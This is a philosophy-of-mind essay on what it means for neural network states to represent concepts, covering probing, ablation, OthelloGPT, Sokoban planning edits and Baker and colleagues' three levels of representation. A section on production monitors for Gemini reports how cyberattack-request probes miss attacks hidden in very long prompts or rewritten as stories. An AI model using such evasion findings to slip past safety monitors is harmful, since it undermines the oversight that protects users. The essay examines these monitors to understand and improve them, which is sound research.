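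In Othello, what helps to predict the text is also true of the board. With ordinary text, such as the flat-earther's essay, what helps to predict the text can be false, and training then favours prediction over truth. Suppose that of 100 training sentences about how long a goldfish remembers things, 80 use "seconds" and 20 use "months", which is correct. A model that gives "seconds" a probability of 0.8 and "months" 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50. One that gives "months" a probability of 0.99 and "seconds" 0.01 has an average penalty of 3.69. A state that tracked the truth could still help the model predict which texts would use "months", but only in combination with information about who was writing.

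Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin doubts that predicting the next word is a suitable way to give states functions concerning the world. They also describe Mollo and Millière's reply that later training can do this. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If people prefer accurate answers, this training will favour states that help to produce them. On this view, a model doesn't need cameras or a body to represent the world, and having them wouldn't be enough.

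But people can only reward what they believe to be accurate. If most of them think goldfish forget everything in seconds, this training also favours the wrong answer. Rewarding a model for programs that run correctly would avoid this problem, because whether a program works doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### A trained network with no history

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact copy of himself that forms by chance when particles collide. Swampman talks like Davidson and would fool Davidson's family. But no selection produced Swampman's brain, so according to teleosemantics its states have no functions or contents, which many people find hard to believe.

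Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two networks would give the same answers and the same results on any probe or removal test. On a teleosemantic theory, the trained network's horse state could represent horses while the same state in the random network represented nothing. An ordinary copy of the trained network's file doesn't raise this problem, because training selected the weights that were copied.

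Dretske defended this kind of conclusion by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles an exact replica of his car, except that the needle on the fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. He thought it would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, because nobody designed it to do anything. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about imaginary cases can't settle what representation is, just as people's first impressions can't settle whether a liquid that looks like water is water.

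Yetman's account implies the opposite about the random copy. Yetman holds that a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. None of these conditions concerns history, so the copy could meet them all.

Yetman also doesn't require the behaviour to be successful. Someone who always reads a map with north and south reversed will get lost, but is still using a map. A teleosemanticist could reply that it is a map because someone made it for finding the way, which is a fact about its history.

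However, Yetman doesn't try to explain what determines a state's content, and leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text. A chance copy might therefore have a representation on this account, but there is no answer yet to when that representation is wrong. Teleosemantics offers an answer for trained networks, but applying it requires knowing how the network was trained. Someone who has a model's weights but not its training data may be unable to tell whether a state has the function of indicating horses or grass.

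## Does a state represent a concept that the model never uses?

Even without the training data, a researcher can find out whether a network uses a state now, by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes. Take a tiny network that receives two facts about a photograph, whether it shows daylight and whether it shows a horse, and has to report only the daylight. It has two hidden neurons. The first, *a*, is 1 in daylight and 0 otherwise. The second, *b*, is 1 if there is a horse and 0 if there isn't. The output is

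output = 1 × a + 0 × b.

A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) detects horses with 100 per cent accuracy, so *b* meets Kim's condition. Yet setting *b* to 0 for every photograph changes none of the network's outputs.

Training doesn't necessarily remove a neuron like this. While the weight on *b* is zero, changing *b* can't lower the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights leading into *b*. Once the network's daylight output is correct, gradient descent doesn't change the weight on *b* either. Only an extra penalty on large weights would gradually shrink the weights leading into *b*.

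### Concepts that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for something similar in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of these models only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, using about 70,000 pairs. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. They trained other models on the same number of pairs of mixed tense.

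They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell past from present tense on new sentences. The verbs in the probes' test sentences didn't occur in their training sentences. Across four kinds of model, the probes were right 78 to 83 per cent of the time when the model had been trained only on the past tense, and 80 to 83 per cent when it had been trained on both tenses. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

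Most of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained models on the full data with random word vectors instead, the accuracy of the probes for tense fell from between 75 and 84 per cent to between 60 and 63 per cent. If these states have the function of indicating tense, they probably got it when the word vectors were trained, because tense helps to predict the surrounding words.

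The experiment shows that a model can contain information its task doesn't require. The model may still use that information, because a network can depend on something that doesn't help it. If every training sentence is in the past tense, training can't correct a model whose answers would change with the tense. Finding out whether they do requires an intervention.

### Removing a concept from the activations

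Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that a probe reads and measured what happened to the model's predictions. For a yes-or-no concept, they trained a linear probe, scaled its direction w to length 1, and replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

In the earlier example, the direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8), and one picture's activation, (0.2, 1.5, 0.9), extended 1.62 along it. Removing the direction from the activation leaves (0.2, 0.528, −0.396), which extends 0 along it. A new probe may still find the concept in what is left, so the researchers repeated the procedure until linear probes did no better than always guessing the most common label.

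They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. In one experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94 per cent of the time before they removed anything.

| Concept removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
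| Names of people, places, etc. | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

BERT's predictions clearly depended on parts of speech, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries look more like *b*, because a probe could find them but predictions were very slightly better without them. Across the six concepts tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

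Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. Removing them from the last layer can show only that the final step doesn't need them. The result also depended on the task. The information made almost no difference when the word was visible in BERT's input, but it helped slightly when BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it was trained to do. BERT predicted 58 per cent of hidden words correctly, and removing information about where phrases end lowered that by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

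The last row of the table is harder to interpret because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the activation, whichever directions are removed. When the researchers restored the correct grammatical relations and retrained the output, accuracy recovered to only 74 per cent, so the procedure had removed other information too.

Newer methods remove less. For a yes-or-no concept, mean projection removes only the direction that joins the average "yes" activation to the average "no" activation. The two averages then coincide, so no linear probe can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activation. LEACE has the same aim and changes the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both methods with the repeated procedure. In two of three cases, the repeated procedure did less damage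 than removing random directions, which is a reason to doubt conclusions based on that procedure. This didn't happen with either newer method.

### Harding's three tests

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding combines probing and intervention in a single framework. A set of activations represents a concept, in this framework, if it carries information about the concept, the system uses that information to perform a task, and an activation can misrepresent the concept. Harding intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and they are compatible with different theories of content.

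To test whether a state carries information about a concept, a researcher checks whether a probe for the concept succeeds on new inputs. To test whether the system uses that information, the researcher ablates it by changing the activation so that probes for the concept become less certain, while probes for other concepts give nearly the same answers as before. If the system used the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the concept. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If it was using the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring both probabilities closer to 50 per cent. If the model switched to "was", which is also singular, its output might be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had used the singular subject.

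Ideally, the edit would reduce the certainty of every plausible probe, because later layers may use a different direction from the one a single probe finds. Harding recommends approximating this with several probes.

The test for misrepresentation is to correct the activation. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while changing everything else as little as possible. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, that supports her explanation.

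In the toy network, *b* passes the test for information but fails the test for use. Suppose *b* is mistakenly 1 for a photograph of a cow. Correcting it to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so by this test *b* did not misrepresent the cow. The same is true of any state that has no effect on the output, however badly it matches the photograph.

Even if a state passes all three tests, what it represents can still be unclear. Suppose a network calls a cow at dusk a horse. Lowering its horse state may improve the answer whether that state means *horse* or *horse-like outline*, so the disjunction problem remains. Harding also allows that when no edit can separate two correlated concepts, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

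### Editing a board and a plan

The best-known positive case is OthelloGPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, so changing the colour of one piece can change which moves are legal. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained the model, edited its activations until their probes classified one piece as the other colour. The model's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, even though its input had not changed. Nanda and colleagues later did the same using simpler linear directions for a player's own pieces and the opponent's.

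If editing a state makes the model produce the legal moves for a particular different board, that is stronger evidence that the model uses the state than a drop in accuracy would be. Many kinds of damage can lower accuracy, but very few would produce those moves.

Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban network in a similar way. They designed puzzles with a short solution, which the network normally chose, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations for squares at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random lists of numbers of about the same size.

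In the network's last layer, edits to the player's route succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random lists. Edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random lists. The random results for the player's route varied so much that some random lists must have worked quite often. With only two routes available, anything that keeps the network off the short one can look like a successful change of plan. The last-layer result for boxes is therefore more convincing. The first-layer result for boxes was weaker, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent for random lists.

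The probes showed only that the activations co-vary with future pushes, but the edits show that the activations help cause those pushes. This makes the state more like an intention than a perception. If a box goes somewhere else, it might be more natural to say that the network changed its plan than that the state was false.

### Boxes and rearrangements

In other cases, interventions have changed what researchers think a state is about. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, then instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and finally an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

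The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B at the final "the". For objects that the text mentioned, probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance is 50), while the accuracy of probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30 per cent (chance is about 12). They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts when it reaches the question, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

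Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles "remove" with a kind of tag that suppresses the object's name. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the tag co-varies with the jar's absence from Box 2, and someone using a probe might well conclude that the tag represents this absence. But the tag lowers the probability of "jar" for every box, so its effect fits "the answer isn't 'jar'" better. Such a model would probably make mistakes if, for example, the text removed a jar from one box and then asked about a box containing another jar. They used the mechanism to predict new kinds of failure, and confirmed them in the model's answers. Cancelling the tag partly repaired the errors, much as in Harding's test for misrepresentation.

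Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a more abstract version of the problem, in which a model has to give the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. They combined probes with activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a series x, and then on a series x′ that differs only in its first rearrangement and so has a different answer. She runs x′ again, but copies in some of the activations from x. The effect is

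(L after patching − L for x′) ÷ (L for x − L for x′),

where L is the log-probability of x's answer minus that of x′'s answer. If L is 4 for x, −4 for x′ and 2 after patching, the effect is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, so the copied activations restored three quarters of the difference.

The models consistently learned one of two methods. One combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so that eight rearrangements need three layers. The other first computes whether the whole series amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. The model then finds the right order by combining rearrangements in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no good evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one after another.

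A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about whether x is odd or even, and patching can test whether the model relies on that information. If it does, copying part of the activations from x should help more when x and x′ are both odd or both even than when one is odd and the other is even, because the model has then already correctly ruled out half of the orders.

### Tracing what a probe reads

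Other recent results show a much looser connection between what a probe can find and what a model uses than these examples might suggest. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which parts of a language model's computation produce a probe's score. They used a tool that approximates the computation with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each text, they found the features that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next word, then removed features that belonged to only one group.

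In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the probe for toxic language lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next-word prediction changed the most likely word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. In the researchers' example, a report quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform…". The model can register the abuse and still predict a neutral word such as "removed".

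The separation is less complete than it appears from these figures. Some features contributed to both, and removing those changed the next word in 38 per cent of cases. For truthfulness, removing the features specific to the probe changed the next word in 25 per cent of cases. Palit and colleagues also recorded only whether the most likely next word changed, so they would have missed smaller changes in probability and effects on a word several sentences later.

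*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related mismatch in models that answer "True" or "False". The paper ranks features by how much weight a probe gave them, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference between the answers. Many features that the probe weighted heavily seemed to have little effect on the answer.

The layer where a probe works best may also not be the layer where the information matters most. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives two examples. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along a single direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, but editing that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, a probe worked in particular layers, but editing the single direction had no effect.

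A researcher can also calculate, without making an edit, how quickly the loss would change if the activation moved slightly in each direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, did this for twelve concepts at 19 points in the training of two language models. They measured what share of the loss's sensitivity lay along a probe's directions. If an activation has 1,024 numbers, a random direction accounts for 1/1,024 of the sensitivity on average, so a direction that accounts for 1/128 has eight times the expected share. They repeated the calculation for random labels to exclude effects of recognising individual words.

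After the first few dozen training steps, sensitivity was higher for the real concept than for the random labels in about 90 per cent of the measurements in the larger model. Most of these concepts are therefore unlike *b* in the toy network, where the loss is completely insensitive to *b*. For parts of speech, however, sensitivity peaked early in training and then declined, while probe scores generally kept rising. A high probe score at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of how much the predictions depend on the concept at that point.

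### How an edit can mislead

Small changes to the toy network show how interventions can give the wrong answer. Suppose its output is

output = a + max(0, b − 5).

Since *b* is always 0 or 1, it still has no effect on any real photograph. But if a researcher sets *b* to 10, the output rises by 5, and she may conclude that the network uses *b*. Removing a direction can cause the same problem, because it sets the activation's component along that direction to zero, a value that may never normally occur. Replacing the component with its value from another input is safer, although the combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

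If a model has redundant copies of a concept, removing one copy may not reveal that the model uses the concept. For example, if the output depends on max(b, c), and *b* and *c* both copy the concept, setting either to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 changes the answer for every horse. This is a reason to keep removing directions until no probe succeeds, although Elazar and colleagues removed nearly all of BERT's last layer that way.

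Correlated concepts cause a different error. Suppose one neuron is 1 for horses and another is 1 for saddles, and the network has to report saddles. In the researcher's photographs, 60 per cent of the horses have a saddle and no saddle appears without a horse. The difference between the average activations with and without a horse is then (1, 0.6). Mean projection removes this direction, which changes the activations for a saddled horse from (1, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.29). If the network reports a saddle when the second number exceeds 0.5, it will miss every saddle, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network used the information about horses. If she had calculated the direction from photographs in which horses and saddles were uncorrelated, she would have removed (1, 0), which doesn't change the saddle neuron.

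Whether a model seems to use a state also depends on which output researchers measure. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied puzzle-solving networks that keep two internal states. Disabling one of them hardly changed the share of individual symbols that the network got right, but it lowered the rate of valid paths by 32.5 per cent. Measuring only the symbols would have made the state seem almost unused. In the same networks, probes could predict many facts about the puzzles, but removing the directions they had found had about the same effect as removing random ones.

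Steering, or increasing an activation along some direction to change a model's behaviour, has a further limitation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature does more than passively co-vary with the bridge.

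It does show that the feature can affect the output, but ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range. An effect on the output also doesn't show what a direction normally carries. The last layer of any language model has a direction that raises the probability of the word "horse". Adding enough of it will make the model write "horse", even if the model's activations never extended along that direction when a text was about horses. The evidence about the bridge is stronger because the feature also responds specifically to the bridge. A test of normal use would also lower the feature when the text is about the bridge and check whether the model's output stops reflecting that subject.

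### Does representing require use?

One argument for requiring use is that representations are supposed to explain what a system does. If we say that a model output "is" because it represented the subject as singular, we imply that its output would have been different without that representation. But *b* explains nothing that the toy network does. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a sceptic's argument that finding a correlation doesn't yet show that a state is about anything, because any model that learns to predict data from a complex process will contain quantities that correlate with parts of that process.

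On the other hand, suppose you remember the colour of the front door of a house you once lived in, but you never think about it again and the memory has no effect on anything you do. The memory still seems to be about the door, and to be wrong if you remember a green door as red.

A defender of the use requirement can reply that you would use the memory if someone asked you about the door. Baker and colleagues distinguish states that carry information, states whose information is usable, and states that something actually uses. Your memory is usable even if nobody ever asks. The toy network cannot use *b*, because no photograph would make the output depend on it.

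Many of the states that appear idle in intervention experiments may be more like the memory. The features that registered the abusive message didn't affect the next word, but they might affect the answer if someone asked whether the message was offensive. To show that a model never uses a state, a researcher would have to test many kinds of output. Harding's criterion is narrower, because it concerns use for a particular task.

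A harder case for the use requirement is a network in which *b* affects the output until someone sets its outgoing weight to zero. *b* still responds to horses exactly as before, but if representing requires present use or usability, it no longer represents them. This seems odd, since a person who lost the ability to speak or act might still remember a horse. Teleosemantics can avoid this result by saying that *b* keeps the function it acquired when it affected the output. The same reply wouldn't make the original *b* a representation, because that *b* never had such a function.

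The requirement also needs to specify which system's use counts. A probe reads *b* and bases its answer on it. If we treat the network and the probe as one system, that system uses *b*, so any state that a probe can read successfully would count as used. A defender of the requirement therefore has to exclude the probe, presumably because the question is what the network represents and the probe is not part of the network. But developers often add a new layer to a finished network and train it to use the existing activations. If the new layer starts to read *b*, the enlarged network uses *b*, although neither *b* nor its relation to horses has changed.

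## Is there a sense of "represent" in which co-variation is enough?

Researchers who agree on every fact about a network may still disagree about whether a neuron represents horses if it tracks them perfectly but never affects the network's output. Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that any single concept of representation would satisfy everyone in even their own group. They sort existing concepts into three levels, and co-variation is enough at Level 1.

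### The three levels

At Level 1, an internal state represents something if the state carries information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and the dependence isn't spurious. The system doesn't have to need the information or be able to use it. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

Level 1 requires much less than Kim's condition. Suppose half of a set of photographs show horses, and a state occurs for 51 per cent of the horse photographs and 50 per cent of the others. Learning whether the state occurred removes only about 0.00007 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a photograph shows a horse. Even this small dependence is enough for the state to represent horses at Level 1.

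The word "spurious" excludes a chance correlation between a state and coin-toss labels. It presumably also excludes the correlation between the melanoma state and the microscope lens, which researchers created by editing test photographs. The barometer case is less clear, because the barometer's reading and the coming storm have a common cause, and some people would call that correlation spurious.

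At Level 2, the system must also be able to use the information. The information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could act on, or both. It can meet one condition without the other. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object a person is looking at, which is useful for almost everything, but extracting it takes much more processing. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a form that is easy to read, although texture doesn't help the rat find food and would only become useful if the rat looked for a place to climb out. Linear probing is a typical Level 2 method because the researcher chooses a concept she thinks is relevant and assumes that the system can use information in a linear format.

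At Level 3, the state has to affect what the system does. Suppose someone watches a field of moving dots and judges which way most of them are going. Many states in their nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots or small clusters. All of these states could help with the judgement, so they are all representations at Level 2, but only those that do help are representations at Level 3. The evidence that a visual area called MT represents motion includes experiments in which changing its activity changed a monkey's decisions.

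Level 1 is common in machine learning. Neuroscientists also often collect Level 1 evidence by showing that a neuron's responses correlate with something an animal sees, though people often take the word "represents" to imply that other parts of the brain use the information. Philosophers tend to work at Level 3, and interpretability researchers increasingly do too. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody did the opposite.

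### The case for the weakest sense

Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, but they give several reasons for working at Level 1. There would be little point in saying a state represents horses if it carried no information about them, so Level 1 picks out the feature that usually matters most. It also lets researchers study what makes one representation better than another. According to one theory, for example, the best representation for a task keeps all the information relevant to the task and nothing else. Almost no real state achieves this, so researchers who want to measure how far a state falls short need a definition of "representation" that includes poor ones.

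Level 1 also avoids some of the problems with Kim's account. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture. At Level 1 it represents all three, so we don't have to choose one. Likewise, a state that co-varies with both horses and horse genes represents both, which is acceptable because Level 1 isn't an account of belief.

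For some purposes, Level 1 is the right concept. Suppose a hospital wants to share a network's activations without revealing which patients are women. It needs to know whether anyone could recover a patient's sex from the activations by any method, however complicated. Whether the network uses that information doesn't affect the patients' privacy.

Goldstein and Levinstein use probes to argue for a more ambitious claim. They start from a tradition, which includes Dretske, that connects representation with information. Dretske required the state to make the situation certain, but others in this tradition require only that it make the situation more probable. Suppose a probe that receives only a network's activations correctly indicates almost every time whether a cat is present. The activations must then carry information about cats, because the probe has no other source. Goldstein and Levinstein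 conclude that the activations likely represent the cat, and that "at the very least" they carry mutual information with the presence of cats.

If the probe succeeds on new pictures, it is hard to dispute that the activations carry the information. Concluding that they represent it requires the further premise that representing is a matter of carrying information, and Goldstein and Levinstein say only what would follow if that premise were true. They are looking for states that can be true or false, and dependence alone doesn't make a state capable of being either. They also point out that a probe for OthelloGPT might recover the list of moves from the activations and then work out the board using rules it learned during its own training. The model would then carry information about the board without representing it, and they turn to interventions to rule this out.

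### Choosing what a state represents

A state usually co-varies with many things, and Kim's critics demand a principle for choosing which one it represents. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, thinks that no natural relation is likely to provide that principle, and that the choice depends partly on what a theorist wants to explain.

Egan's example from vision is a device that calculates how quickly brightness changes from point to point in an image. The device would compute the same mathematical function if it were part of an ear. But in our surroundings, brightness usually changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, so a theorist who wants to explain how people see what is around them describes the device as representing edges. She calls this description a gloss. It connects the mathematics to the ability the theorist set out to explain, but it isn't part of the theory.

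Egan then imagines a planet where light behaves differently, so that the states of an identical device co-vary with shadows. A theorist there would say that the device represents shadows. A textbook written for both planets might say that it represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows, though readers on either planet would find this less helpful. Kim's example of frogs, flies and schmies is similar, but Egan draws a different lesson. The environment limits which contents are reasonable, and the theorist chooses among them based on the purpose of the explanation.

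Egan applies this to the ordinary frog in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. A biologist might say the frog's state means *fly* when explaining the frog's place in its environment, *food* when explaining how it survives, and *small dark moving thing* when explaining how its prey-catching mechanism works. On this view, the descriptions don't compete, so the long dispute over which is correct was a mistake.

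This helps a defender of co-variation, who no longer has to find the single correct content among a state's many correlates. But Egan holds that co-variation justifies assigning a content only if the system uses the state in a way that helps with the task. The idle horse neuron in the daylight network would therefore have no such content.

A commenter on the précis objected that a theorist can't pick out the relevant correlations without already having some idea of what the system is doing, so interpretation is involved from the start. Egan agreed that the ability being explained is described in terms of meaning, but replied that the explanation needn't be. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) disagrees with her, arguing that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of neuroscience.

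One can accept that purposes matter without accepting all of Egan's view. People ask what a network represents because they want to monitor it, explain it or correct it, and these aims require different evidence.

### What a monitor needs

Suppose a company wants to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. It needs a signal that occurs with such requests, and rarely without them, in the traffic it receives. The model itself doesn't have to use the signal. Baker and colleagues describe similar cases in which someone outside a system puts its states to a new use. For example, a login system can recognise people by their brain waves, regardless of what those waves do in the brain.

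*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors of this kind developed at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes on activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no very long prompts in the training data, and tested them on several kinds of input. The short attacks were closest to the training data but still differed from it somewhat.

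| Error | Linear probe, average score | Linear probe, highest running average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

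The first probe fails on long prompts because it scores the activation at every word or part of a word and averages the scores. Suppose 50 words of a request score +4 each and all other words score −1. In a prompt of 100 words, the average is 1.5, well above a threshold of 0. If someone hides the same request in 900,000 words of code, the average is almost exactly −1.

The probe in the next column also uses a linear probe trained in the same way, but it calculates a running average that gives recent words the most weight, and reports the highest value. It finds nearly all the attacks in long prompts, so the activations still carry the information there, and the probe in the first column failed because of how it combined its scores. But the running-average probe also flags far too many harmless prompts, because a few words among hundreds of thousands are likely to score highly by chance. The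 selected probe passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten words, and reports the highest average.

The 99.1 per cent therefore shows that a high score on one kind of input is weak evidence that a monitor will work on another. It isn't evidence that Gemini stops representing cyberattacks when prompts are long. How well a monitor must perform also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Real attacks are rare, so false alarms could easily outnumber them, as in the example with rare horses. Kramár and colleagues accordingly gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that its probes ranked conversations about as well as some medium-sized language models trained for the purpose. But when the threshold allowed false alarms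 on only 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model.

Some users will also look for inputs that break the correlation a monitor for attacks relies on. When Kramár and colleagues had another model rewrite attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly whether the prompts were harmful, missed 21 per cent. The research still informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, and a company could reasonably use such a probe without taking a view on what Gemini represents.

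### What explanations and corrections need

The error rates in the table would be the same even if no later layer of Gemini used the information that the probes read, so they can't explain why Gemini refused one request and answered another. Explaining that requires evidence that later layers use the information. There is similar evidence for the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain. Stimulating it electrically makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

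Level 3 would be too strict for some other explanations. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who memorises a phrase in a foreign language by its sound. At first the memory has almost no effect on what they do when they hear the language, but it may help to explain how they later learn to understand it. A researcher studying how a model acquires an ability could have a similar reason to care about states the model doesn't use yet.

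We need a standard of correctness to say that a model is mistaken. When a monitoring probe misses a request for help with an attack, it has made a mistake, because the company gave it the task of finding such requests. It doesn't follow that Gemini has misrepresented anything.

People sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that the fusiform face area responds to the outlet exactly as it does to a face. At Level 1, its state then represents *face or outlet* and is accurate in both cases. At Level 2, the response to the outlet is an error if the area's task is to help people recognise one another, but Level 2 doesn't settle which task is the right one to consider.

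Egan accepts this consequence. In poor light, the visual device in her example may respond to a shadow as it normally responds to an edge. It still computes the same mathematical function, and its response is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is there. A defender of teleosemantics would want the standard for a mistake to come from what the device is for, regardless of what a theorist is trying to explain. On both views, the standard comes from something other than the co-variation.

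An engineer can supply the standard herself by deciding that a state is supposed to indicate horses, and this is probably all she needs to debug a horse detector.

### Does the weak sense say too little?

The obvious complaint about Level 1 is that it counts nearly everything as a representation. Green leaves represent past sunlight. Because statistical dependence runs in both directions, the sunlight also represents the leaves, and a horse in a field represents the state it causes in your brain. The pixels of a photograph represent every concept that anyone could decode from them, so if a layer of an image classifier represents horses at Level 1, that means only that the earlier calculations haven't destroyed all the information about horses. The hospital would want to know this, but it reveals very little about what the network has learned or how it works.

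A defender can reply that the weak sense is harmless if people say they are using it. Baker and colleagues similarly advise computer scientists to be precise about the concept of representation they have in mind. A reader can check whether a paper keeps to the weak sense by replacing "the model represents x" with "x is decodable from the model's activations" and seeing whether the argument still works.

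*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) passes this test. It uses the phrase "internal representation of harmfulness", but it tests whether a linear classifier trained on one model still separates harmful from harmless prompts in a later version. Replacing the phrase would not change the experiment or its conclusion.

Other papers shift between these senses of "represent". Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for several properties, including one they call "high-stakes awareness". The labels recorded whether a situation was high-stakes, not whether the model was aware of it. The best AUROC was 0.996 on prompts like the training data and 0.774 on real conversations.

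Bajwa and Poesio's probes for high stakes worked best at layer 20 of 32, whereas *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had used layer 31 of 80 in a larger model. They suggest that the larger model may develop an "internal understanding of the stakes" earlier. If we replace "understanding" with decodability, the suggestion is that the stakes can be decoded at a relatively earlier layer in the larger model, which is not a claim about understanding. This may be true, although the two studies chose their layers by different measures.

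Bajwa and Poesio have evidence beyond co-variation because they also intervened on the model. They added directions to its activations and asked it yes-or-no questions about conversations, treating its answers as a measure of its perception. For high stakes in real conversations, adding one direction changed the answers by 1.34 times the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. This is evidence that the direction can affect what the model says about the stakes. The model's own replies hardly changed. Their score for how strongly they showed the behaviour rose from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

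However, the direction with this large effect came from subtracting average activations, and it scored only 0.737 as a detector. The best detector, which used logistic regression, changed the answers by only 0.32. On one test of deception, a logistic-regression probe had an AUROC above 0.95, yet adding directions found by the same method made the model slightly *less* inclined to call a conversation deceptive. So a high probe score is poor evidence for "perception", even in the sense of affecting the model's answers. Defining "represents" weakly at the start of the paper wouldn't have prevented this problem, because the paper makes its stronger claims with the words "awareness", "perception" and "understanding".
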